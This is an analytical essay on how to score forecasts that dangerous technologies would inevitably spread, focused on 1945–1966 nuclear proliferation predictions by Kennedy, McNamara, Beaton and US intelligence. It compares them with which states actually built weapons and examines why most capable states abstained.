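# Forecasts that dangerous technologies would inevitably spread, and what happened

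## What a forecast of inevitable spread claims, and how to score one

Since 1945, officials, scientists and commentators have often predicted that a dangerous technology would spread and that nobody could prevent it. The first predictions were about nuclear weapons. Later ones were about ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical and biological weapons, encryption software, human cloning, human embryo editing, armed drones and, since about 2023, artificial intelligence. An inevitability forecast is a claim that someone will build a technology, or that it will spread, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Proliferation is the spread of a technology to holders who did not have it before. Some of these forecasts came true and some failed. Many are hard to judge because the people who made them left out the date, the number, or what would count as being wrong.

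In 1998 Andy Grove, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, stated the claim in about its broadest form: "Whatever can be done, will be done." If established firms hold back, he said, newcomers will step in, and if regulation blocks one industry, another will grow up without regulation. He concluded, "Stopping them is not an option." The media scholar Dave Karpf quotes these remarks in a 2024 essay on old predictions about cloning.

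*Keynote Transcript* (Grove, 1998), the text of an August speech to the Academy of Management, describes how newcomers displace established firms. In Grove's example, small mills began in the late 1970s to sell low-quality steel that was good enough for reinforcing bars. The big producers gave up that low-margin business without much regret, and the small mills then improved their steel until they were competing for steel plate. This pattern requires buyers who want the product and entrants who can start with a cheap, inferior version. There may be no such version of a nuclear weapon or a cloned child. Grove also warned that not every cheap product follows this path.

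In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more careful version, which he called the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The condition is about research as a whole, so it would still be met if a treaty ended work on a single weapon. On Bostrom's reasoning, people would still reach the capability later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding had made the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would do. A ban can therefore delay a capability, on this view, but probably can't prevent it permanently.

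Bostrom did not present the conjecture as certain. A capability that physics allows might be too hard to reach even after an indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research continued everywhere else, and advocates of a permanent ban are betting on that. Bostrom also limited the conjecture to "important basic" capabilities, whereas *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, extends it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A world without cloned babies would count against that broader version sooner than against Bostrom's, since it is doubtful that cloning a baby is an important basic capability in his sense.

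### Four claims in one word

People who call a technology inevitable may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to the next:

1. Someone will invent it.
2. Someone will use it.
3. Many people, firms or states will come to hold it.
4. No policy can change this.

Bostrom's conjecture is only about invention. He noted that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Grove asserted in the same statement that technologies would be invented, that they would be used, and that policy was futile. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed defended his plan to clone a human being by writing that someone else would do it if he did not. He was predicting a first user, and would have needed a further argument to predict widespread cloning.

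Wide ownership does not follow from invention either. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the example of the refrigerator. Households could have had refrigerators that burned natural gas, but they ended up with electric motors because, according to the article, the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose. Commercial competition between two kitchen appliances is very different from arms control, but the example is enough to show that people being able to make something does not mean everyone will have it.

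In a 1995 debate in *Harper's Magazine*, which Elon University reproduces in a collection of predictions, Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, called it inevitable that the internet would grow into the dominant force in the culture. He added that what people chose to do about it was not inevitable, though those who refused it would be like the Amish, "Noble, but marginal." Kelly thus held that individuals could abstain but that their abstention would not affect the technology's overall spread. That may be right about personal refusal, but it does not settle what a law could do, since a law that forbids sale or manufacture applies to everyone in a country at once.

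The claim that policy is futile matters most to a government and is the hardest to establish. One control that holds is enough to refute it for that technology, but a failed control does not prove it, because an earlier or stricter one might have worked. Karpf argues that talk of inevitability moves a debate from "if" to "when", so advocates no longer have to show that the technology is desirable. He bases this on one episode, the cloning debate, and a speaker's motive is not evidence that the forecast is false. But he identifies a real error, which is to treat evidence that a technology is feasible as if it showed that regulating it is pointless. That conclusion needs a good deal of further argument.

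A counterexample to the futility claim must also be a technology that somebody wanted, not just one that few people hold. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, applies a test of this kind in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up out of concern about harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. This screens out technologies that hardly anyone wanted, whose absence shows little about restraint. But the test is too narrow for judging forecasts. It would exclude a state that forgoes a weapon out of self-interest because its rivals would answer in kind, even though a forecast that the state would acquire the weapon was still wrong.

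### What to record about a forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with the event, the number of holders and the date the forecaster gave. President John F. Kennedy's 1963 warning about nuclear weapons gave a number and a decade, so it is far easier to judge than Grove's remark. When a forecast gives a number, the fair way to score it is to count only new holders. Someone who predicts twelve owners of a device when there are already four has predicted eight new ones. If only two more appear, the forecast has done badly, even though the total of six is half of the predicted twelve.

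A scorer next needs to establish whether the forecast was conditional, meaning that it claimed something would happen unless someone took a named step. Suppose an engineer says that ten firms will be selling a surveillance device by 2035 unless parliament requires a licence. If parliament does nothing and two firms sell the device, she was wrong. If parliament requires the licence and two firms sell it, her forecast was not tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened by 2035 had parliament done nothing. A neighbouring country without licences might offer a rough comparison. Bostrom counts predictions of the form "if x is done, y will result" among the beliefs about the future that are most worth improving. People choosing between policies need such predictions because they need to know what each policy would lead to.

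A record of a forecast should include who made it and what they stood to gain. The Independent advised its readers to treat Grove's views on the internet with some care, since his company, the world's largest maker of computer chips, stood to gain from getting as many people online as possible, whether or not it did them any good. MIT Technology Review pointed to the lecture fees and book contracts that reward people who claim special knowledge of the future. In a shorter 2009 entry for a handbook on the philosophy of technology, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom warned that published predictions of human extinction may be gloomier than informed opinion in general, because people who think a threat is severe are more likely to write books about it. These influences don't change whether a forecast came true, but they do affect how much weight to give agreement among forecasters,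 since predictions from people who sell the same product are not independent.

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing what controls governments, companies or scientists tried, if any. If nobody tried to control a technology, its spread doesn't test the claim that control is futile.

The last entry is the outcome as of December 2026, which leads to one of four verdicts. A forecast *came true* if the event happened at about the scale and by about the date forecast. It *came true late or in part* if the event happened after that date, or if a substantial share of it happened, such as most of the predicted new holders or one of two predicted events. It *failed* if the date passed and little or none of it had happened. Otherwise it is *still open*. A conditional forecast also stays open, with a note of the reason, if someone took the named step and the event did not happen. Two careful people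 could disagree over whether a third of the predicted number is a partial success or a failure, so the figures matter more than the label.

### Where the scoring gets difficult

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that helps cause the action that prevents it from coming true. Suppose a toxicologist predicts in 2030 that twenty countries will be making a certain poison by 2040. Alarmed by the forecast, governments restrict the one ingredient that every recipe needs, and in 2040 only three countries make the poison. The forecast failed as worded, but the toxicologist can reply that the warning achieved its purpose.

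The strength of the reply depends on what she said in 2030. If she said that the poison would spread unless governments restricted the ingredient, she has nothing to retract. If she said that nothing could stop it, she was wrong, because the restriction did. A forecast of inevitable spread is still wrong if it prompted the policy that stopped the spread. The reply also needs evidence that governments acted at least partly because of the warning, and that their action made a difference. Without that evidence, anyone whose alarm came to nothing could claim credit for preventing a disaster.

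A forecast can also help bring about the spread it predicts. An MIT Technology Review article warned that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so, because few people try to fight what they think is settled. The article did not document a case of this. When it does happen, the forecast comes true, but the spread is poor evidence that control would have failed.

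Leaving out the date causes a different problem, because the forecast can then never be proven wrong. Suppose a columnist writes in 1990 that car thieves will one day all own a gadget that opens any lock. If they don't own one in 2000, or even in 2050, he can answer that the day has not come yet. Grove's remark that "Whatever can be done, will be done" has the same defect. If it had a deadline, a single thing that people could do but had not done by then would refute it, but without one, any such thing might still be done later.

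Bostrom deliberately set no deadline for his conjecture, because he was writing about the long run. In the shorter entry he asks people who doubt that some technology will ever arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only its timing, and he tries them with intervals from fifty years to ten thousand. That is a fair question about the far future, but a government weighing a treaty has a nearer horizon, and fifty years without a weapon may be most of what it hoped to get. The same entry also shows that a date makes a forecast easier to check. Bostrom lists Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) among works that predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s, and once those decades had passed, readers could see that the prediction had failed. Phrases such as "soon" or "within our lifetime" set a rough deadline. If a forecast has no deadline and the event has not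 happened, the forecast remains open, and it is useful to record for how many years.

An outcome is unresolved when the event has not occurred but the forecast still allows time for it. Suppose a small group could make some new poison at home. One forecaster puts the chance of an attack at one in ten each year, another puts it at one in a hundred, and thirty years pass without an attack. If the chance was one in ten every year, the probability of thirty years without an attack was 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%. If it was one in a hundred, the probability was 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74%. Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible at the start should now favour the lower one by about seventeen to one, though an attack remains possible under both. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If the ingredients get cheaper or the method gets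 easier, as Bostrom expects of neglected technologies in general, thirty years without an attack are weaker evidence about the next thirty.

People can also be too confident that they can contain a technology. *The Invisible Future*, in a chapter that replies to the computer scientist Bill Joy, uses the nuclear example to show how fallible predictions about technology and society are, whether optimistic or gloomy. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it says, forecasters tried to erase the horror with visions of a utopian future. Forecasts of containment are scored the same way as forecasts of spread. If a minister says in 2030 that export licences will keep a device within four countries until 2050, and a fifth country builds one in 2041, the forecast has failed, and it is fair to ask what interest the minister had in defending the licences. Without a date, a forecast of containment can be proved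 false but never finally proved true, which is the reverse of an undated forecast of spread.

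## Nuclear weapons: the forecasts of 1945 to 1966 against the outcome

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States exploded its first in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel had probably assembled its first by 1967, though it has never confirmed having any. India exploded a device in 1974. South Africa built six weapons and had dismantled them by the early 1990s. Pakistan tested in 1998, though it could probably have done so from the mid-1980s, and North Korea tested in 2006. All except South Africa still have nuclear weapons.

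Between 1945 and 1966 officials and scholars, mostly American and British, drew up lists of states that might acquire nuclear weapons. Most of these lists were much longer than the list of states that did. In *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey for the Brookings Institution, Yusuf (2009) finds that the forecasts were far gloomier than what happened, and that independent experts were gloomier than the intelligence agencies. Both findings hold up, but several of the best-known forecasts are, on a close reading, claims about which states could build a weapon, or about what might happen if diplomacy failed.

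### From 1946 to 1962

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote as early as 1946 that lesser powers "might get hold of atomic weapons". He gave no number or date, so his statement cannot be scored against the outcome.

By 1957 US officials were studying what they called the "fourth country" problem, the chance that another state, perhaps France or China, would acquire nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The State Department's *OIR Contribution to NIE 100-6-57* (1957) contributed to the first National Intelligence Estimate on the subject, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. According to Yusuf, the agencies judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce weapons within ten years from their own resources, and that Canada had the least desire to. They thought that West Germany, or several European states together, might be able to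 do so towards the end of that period. They expected Japan to start a programme but not to hurry. They judged that China, Israel and Australia would need major foreign help to make even one weapon within the ten years.

France tested a weapon in 1960, so the agencies were right about one of their three leading candidates. The other two new nuclear states by 1967 were China and Israel, which the agencies had ranked near the bottom. The agencies correctly saw that both would need foreign help, but underestimated how willing other governments were to give it. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel.

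In September 1960 the agencies estimated that Sweden could build a nuclear weapon in seven to eight years and West Germany in six to eight. They named another seven countries (Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium) that would be able to build one but showed no interest. None of these nine countries has built a weapon. The agencies also thought that China, with Soviet aid, could explode a device between 1962 and 1964, and China exploded one in October 1964.

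Denis Healey, a Labour politician who later became Britain's defence secretary, came closest to claiming that the spread was inevitable. In a pamphlet of March 1960, which Yusuf quotes, he wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" after gaining the means to make them. This statement about the past was probably false when he made it. CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957) had put Canada "within a year from time of decision" of its first weapon, and Canada had not decided to make one. Healey's claim has proved even less accurate as a forecast.

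The National Planning Association, a private American research group, published the most systematic study of 1960. Its three researchers compared countries on measures of technology and industry and concluded that twelve could produce two to four plutonium weapons in five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India, Italy and Switzerland.

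John F. Kennedy made a forecast while running for president, in his third debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960. He said new inventions pointed to "10, 15, or 20 nations", including China, having "a nuclear capacity" before the next presidential term ended in 1964. This wording comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). Yusuf reports it as China "along with 10-20 other nations", which adds one to the total. Four states had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke, and five had them at the end of 1964. If "capacity" meant weapons, the forecast was wrong, since it implied at least six new nuclear states and there was only one.

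Kennedy might have meant only the ability to build nuclear weapons, but figures published in 1962 don't support his forecast even on that reading. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated when each of ten countries would be able to make a bomb. By their dates, Canada, India, China and West Germany would have had the ability by 1965, bringing the total to eight with the four existing nuclear powers.

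Beaton and Maddox also recorded each country's mood, which makes their list more useful than most. They described only China and West Germany as "nuclear" in mood, and noted that the West Germans were seeking an arrangement with allies. They listed Canada, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Israel, Switzerland and Australia as "non-nuclear", and six of those eight have stayed that way. Beaton and Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable states from building, citing India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as states that had held back and would continue to. They were right about Sweden and Canada but wrong about India and Israel, although the description of Israel in their own table as "creating option" was a warning.

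### What happened to the conditions in 1963

On 12 February 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, sent the president a secret memorandum on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a treaty banning nuclear tests. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) summarises the memorandum and reproduces its table of countries. McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow, because the cost "may come down by a factor of 2 to 5 times".

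The table covers nineteen countries, not including South Africa, and one column gives McNamara's rating of how much each wanted the weapon. He rated China's motivation high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate and Sweden's unclear. He rated motivation low in three of the eight countries he named: Australia, India ("low but depends on China") and Japan ("very low but depends on China").

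A reader who used the whole table could have forecast the next ten years almost perfectly. Apart from France, which had already tested, McNamara rated only three countries above "moderate": China, Israel and Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic. He judged Egypt to be more than ten years from a first test. The other two, China and Israel, were the only countries in the table besides France to build a weapon by 1973. India, whose motivation he had tied to China's actions, exploded its device ten years after China's first test.

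The table also leaves out the condition that its figures count from a country's decision to build a bomb. As Lavoy prints it, McNamara gave Canada one to two years before a first test, Sweden two to three, and Italy and Japan five to six. CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), the National Intelligence Estimate of that June, has the same figures with "after decision" beside each. Its estimate was that Canada could have a bomb within two years of choosing to build one, but the table makes this look like a forecast that Canada would have one by 1965.

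On 21 March 1963, five weeks after McNamara's memorandum, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was haunted by the thought that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers" in 1970, up from four at the time, and 15 or 20 in 1975. He also saw the possibility of a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

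Kennedy left out McNamara's grading of motives, which Yusuf thinks heightened the alarm among independent experts. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes the sentence about 1970 but replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis, though it explains that Kennedy was arguing for a test ban. Yusuf says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 "new nuclear states", but Kennedy's totals included the four existing powers, so the number of new states was 11 to 21.

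Whether anyone met Kennedy's condition is debatable. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Kennedy had wanted a broader ban in March, when the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow. Supporters of a comprehensive ban had considered it important for curbing the spread of nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, treats the limited treaty as a sign that efforts to get one had failed.

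On a strict reading, the negotiators did not succeed, so the forecast can be scored. Kennedy had feared ten nuclear powers in 1970 and 15 or 20 in 1975. Counting Israel, there were six in 1970, and seven in 1975 if India's explosion counts. That is two new nuclear powers by 1970 rather than six, and three by 1975 rather than at least eleven. On a looser reading, the limited treaty, followed by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, was the success he had asked for, so his warning was never tested. The strict reading seems fairer, because he was answering a question about one particular negotiation. Even so, he said "may" each time, so the lower counts do not refute him.

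Later writers have made a similar mistake about the intelligence estimate of June 1963. Lavoy read a version in which the CIA had censored the names of the eight countries, and he presumed that they were McNamara's eight. Yusuf also treats the estimate as a repeat of McNamara's forecast. In 2026 the CIA released a fuller text, which names China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. McNamara's list had Australia and South Africa instead of Canada and Italy.

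The agencies wrote that these eight countries had "the physical and financial resources" to build weapons within ten years, but did not predict that they would. They believed that only China had begun a weapons programme and that Israel would probably attempt one unless outside pressure deterred it. They thought a Japanese programme unlikely within the decade and an Italian one "highly unlikely", and they were unsure about Sweden. They doubted that a Chinese test alone would lead India to decide to build weapons, but they expected India to work towards being able to build them quickly. By June 1973 China and Israel had weapons and the other six did not. India exploded a nuclear device eleven months later.

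### The count by country

The table below compares the main lists with what the named countries did. A state counts as a builder if it assembled a weapon or exploded a device.

| Forecast | Countries named | Built by the date given | Built later |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build by 1965 | France, China | India |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | 10 able to build by 1971 | China, Israel | India |
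| McNamara, February 1963 | 8 that might build by 1973 | China, Israel | India, South Africa |
| CIA, June 1963 | 8 able to build by 1973 | China, Israel | India |
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 that might build by 1995 | South Africa, Pakistan | none |

If McNamara's list is read as a forecast, it did best in the end. Two of its eight countries built a nuclear weapon within the forecast period, and two more did so later. The four that never built one are Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, all rich industrial countries.

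The National Planning Association's score is lower than it looks, because it counts France, which had already tested a weapon in February 1960. Of the other eleven countries, one built a weapon within five years and one did so later. The researchers also named fourteen countries that lacked either the trained people or the money, and only South Africa among them went on to build a weapon. The full list had 26 countries but left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers were measuring ability, however, so the countries that could have built a bomb but chose not to are errors only if the list is read as a prediction that they would.

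By 1966, when Beaton published *Must the Bomb Spread?*, China had tested a bomb and he had abandoned the fairly hopeful view of his earlier analysis with Maddox. Yusuf calls the book's scenario perhaps the most pessimistic of the Cold War. Beaton thought eight states might acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985: Canada, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. He thought sixteen more might follow by 1995: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Australia, Indonesia, Turkey and ten European countries (Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Finland, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Yugoslavia).

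South Africa built its weapons within Beaton's first period, and Pakistan was at or near the point of building one when that period ended. None of the sixteen built any, which makes the total two out of 24.

Yusuf gives Beaton's total for 1995 as 32 nuclear states, but the 24 named newcomers and the five powers of 1966 make only 29. The most likely explanation is that Beaton expected three more states to build weapons before 1975. The obvious candidates are India, Israel and Japan, which are on McNamara's list but missing from Beaton's two groups. This is a guess, but if it is right, Beaton's score rises to four out of 27.

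Beaton's forecast was much too high on either count. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, counts seven nuclear-armed states in 1996, including India, and adding Pakistan makes eight. Beaton allowed that arms control agreements might change the course he described, and governments concluded a large one two years later. His forecast was therefore conditional, and under the rule for such forecasts it stays open. The size of the error still counts against it, because it is hard to believe that only a treaty kept Austria, Finland and Greece from building a bomb.

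In January 1966, the year of Beaton's book, the US intelligence agencies issued a new estimate with a much shorter list. They judged that India was the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons within the decade, and that all three would need substantial outside help. India, Pakistan and South Africa later built nuclear weapons. The agencies had no better information about Finnish or Greek industry than Beaton did, but their forecast was more accurate because they considered which countries were likely to want a bomb.

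### Where forecasters expected too little

Analysts sometimes erred in the opposite direction. In 1946 US intelligence expected a Soviet atomic device between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 analysts put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. According to Yusuf, they repeated this estimate in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. The test came nearly four years before the most probable date and most of a year before the earliest.

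China confused the agencies in a different way. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from plants that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. In 1962 the agencies thought that a Chinese test might come as much as several years after 1963, because Soviet aid had dwindled. In June 1963 they had new photographs of what seemed to be a small reactor with a plant for separating plutonium. They estimated how soon that reactor could produce enough plutonium and forecast the first test for early 1964 if everything went well, and for late 1964 or beyond if it did not.

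China tested a nuclear device in October 1964, about when analysts had forecast, but the device used highly enriched uranium. The CIA had not expected China to have that material ready before 1966, and thought 1968 or 1969 more probable. The analysts had based their forecast on a different material, so their method deserves less confidence than the roughly correct date suggests.

Lavoy points out that in the 1966 estimate, the agencies judged South Africa's motivation correctly but underrated its ability to build an arsenal on its own.

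These errors were technical, concerning dates, materials and what a determined government could manage, and they involved states that badly wanted the weapon. The long lists of 1960 to 1966 were wrong about states that did not want it, or did not want it enough, although the analysts mostly judged the technical side of those cases correctly.

### Ability mistaken for intent

Most of the lists began with an inventory of countries' capabilities. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) includes a table rating countries on several requirements for a weapons programme, including supplies of uranium ore. Canada outranks Israel in every column. The table was accurate about ability, but its ranking was the reverse of what happened, because Israel built a weapon within about six years and Canada never has.

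Turning such a table into a forecast requires assuming that states able to build a bomb will want to. Healey stated this assumption openly. Others made it implicitly by leaving out qualifications, such as the words "after decision" or a column of motives. The assumption had some support in 1960, since every state with nuclear weapons had started work on them at about the time it became able to. But there were only four such states, all victors of the Second World War that wanted to remain great powers, so their choices were little evidence of what a state like Belgium would do.

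Pelopidas counts 28 states that had nuclear ambitions and gave them up, and ten that succeeded. He adds that more states ended their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before, the opposite of what one would expect if being able to build weapons made states want them. He puts much of the blame for the mistaken forecasts on the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. The term comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by themselves, and Pelopidas argues that it led experts to picture weapons spreading without anyone deciding to build them.

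The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Healey, the National Planning Association and Kennedy in his debate with Nixon all made their claims in 1960, before Wohlstetter used the word. The June 1963 estimate had "proliferation" in its title, yet it said that political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth or skill. By its figures, a country with a good technical base could reach a first explosion for $140 million to $180 million and then make one or two small weapons a year for $20 million to $30 million, so cost alone was not going to stop West Germany, which had spent some $385 million on peaceful nuclear work since 1956. CIA analysts wrote of Canada that it "has remained out by choice".

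The need for secret knowledge was not much of a barrier either. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, tested this between 1964 and 1967 in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the Cold War term for the next, still unknown, state to acquire the bomb. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons work to design a nuclear explosive from published information alone, and concluded that their design was credible. They did not have to make any plutonium or enriched uranium, which is the slow and expensive part. The result is therefore evidence against relying on secrecy about design, but it does not show how well controlling materials might work.

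Some officials recognized at the time that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, described the decision to build them as a "complex politico-military calculus" that each government made for itself. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urged Washington to study what influenced each government's decision and to act on it directly. Two months later the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel that President Lyndon Johnson had appointed after China's test, told him that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". Yusuf writes that an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies before 1965 treated the spread as inevitable. That may be true of the academic work, but it poorly describes the estimate of June 1963, which correctly forecast two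 more nuclear powers in ten years.

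## Why most states that could build nuclear weapons did not

About three times as many states have been able to make the material for a nuclear weapon as have built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) identifies 31 countries that acquired this ability between 1939 and 2012, only ten of which went on to build weapons. Political scientists use the term nuclear latency for the ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a country if it had at least one plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. This test is generous, since it includes Yugoslavia, whose laboratory equipment could yield only small amounts of plutonium. Still, 22 of the 31 had a plant with some military purpose, so at least twelve states went some way towards a bomb without getting one.

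In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counted 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. (One published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes.) The list of states that had the plants also totals 31, but this is a coincidence.

The number of states that count as having sought nuclear weapons depends on the definitions used. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which adapts Bleek's data, classes a state as "considering" weapons if its leaders looked into acquiring them, or built up relevant capabilities, without a dedicated programme. A state is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to get weapons or to be able to build them at short notice. It possesses them only once it has a device it can deliver, so India's 1974 explosion did not qualify by itself.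 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan never count, because they had no operational control over the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Pelopidas, however, treats those three as nuclear states that disarmed. He also cites a higher total of 39 states with some nuclear activity, whether or not they had decided to seek a weapon, which is still only about a fifth of United Nations members.

By Bleek's count, 14 states explored building nuclear weapons but never launched a programme, and seven others launched one but have not produced a weapon. The explanation for the first group may not apply to the second.

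### Weak demand

One explanation is that most of these states did not want nuclear weapons enough, given the drawbacks and the alternatives. The weapons are expensive and alarm the neighbours. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) argues that their huge, indiscriminate and lasting effects also make them useless for almost all military purposes. On this view, a state sacrifices nothing by abstaining, so there is no reason to expect a new shock to end its restraint. Hymans lists several shocks that might have done so, including India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986 and North Korea's tests from 2006. Yet he wrote that in 2013 fewer states were doing suspicious nuclear work than ever before.

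Egypt may be the best evidence that a threatened state does not always build whatever weapons it can. It started a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when its conventional forces were considerably stronger than Israel's. By the early 1970s it had lost the 1967 war, the conventional balance had turned against it, and Israel's nuclear programme was better known. Yet Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions instead of speeding up its programme. Pelopidas says that Egypt's resources in the 1960s equalled or exceeded those of Israel and Pakistan when they began their programmes. But McNamara's 1963 table listed Egypt as more than ten years from a first test, so a lack of means may have contributed to the decision.

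Etel Solingen, another political scientist, traces demand for nuclear weapons to domestic politics. A ruling coalition that depends on exports, foreign loans and investment has more to lose from a weapons programme than one that relies on a protected home economy. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, report that since the 1970s decisions to abandon nuclear weapons have been closely associated with decisions to join the world economy.

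Weak demand is too easy an explanation for restraint, because anyone can say afterward that if a government did not build a bomb, it must not have wanted one enough. Supporting the explanation requires evidence of what the government wanted before it decided, and of what would have changed its mind.

### Allies as protectors and as enforcers

A state may want a bomb less if a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend it. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) classify states by the threat they faced, their strength relative to their adversaries and the protection they had from allies. They argue that a threatened state with a reliable protector gains little from its own weapon. A weak state without a protector may want one badly, but an enemy may attack before the weapon is ready.

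A promise to defend a state also gives the protector leverage over it, because the protector can threaten to withdraw its troops. Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms transfers, economic sanctions, civil nuclear cooperation and sabotage among the tools the United States has used to keep adversaries and allies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Security guarantees did not stop Britain and France, which built nuclear weapons while under American protection. Many other states have had neither a bomb nor a nuclear protector, so guarantees can't be the main reason most of the world abstained. They better explain why the rich, threatened allies of the United States did, and those allies made up most of the 1960s lists of countries expected to build weapons.

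### The treaty of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognises only the five states that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants to weapons. In exchange, members may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice.

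The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could restrain states through inspections, which reassure a government that its neighbours are not building nuclear weapons and so remove one reason to build its own. The treaty also supports a norm, a shared rule whose violators can lose their reputation, their career or the cooperation of others.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record looks impressive. The New York Times' *Can 50 Years of Minimizing Nuclear Proliferation Continue?* (2020) counts only four new nuclear states since the treaty took effect in 1970: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The total is right, but the list should include South Africa instead of Israel, which had probably built its first weapon by 1967. India, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the treaty when they built their weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before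 its first test.

That record does not show how much the treaty restrained states, since a government that has already decided against the bomb loses little by signing. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all refused to join at first, and verification was weak. The IAEA mostly inspected the sites that members declared, and learned of Iraq's large secret weapons project only after the 1991 Gulf War.

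Hymans concludes from this that the treaty does not deserve most of the credit. His argument persuasively explains why weapons projects failed, but it is less useful for explaining why other states never started one. Even with weak inspections, the treaty might have discouraged some of those states, and his data would not show this because they do not include projects that never began.

### Control of materials and equipment

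Supply control means restricting the materials, equipment or knowledge that a technology needs. It works best at a bottleneck, which is an input that every producer needs and that is scarce, hard to make or easy to detect. For nuclear weapons, the bottleneck is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Nth Country Experiment left out the work of making this material.

Suppliers had a good deal of leverage over these materials. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, 27 of the 31 capable countries had another state's help building at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant. India's 1974 device contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common rules for nuclear sales.

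Weapons projects became slower and less successful after about 1970. Hymans counts 17 dedicated projects since the start of the nuclear age. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans counts early projects only if they had a clear commitment from the top of government, which must be why he leaves out Sweden's failed effort.

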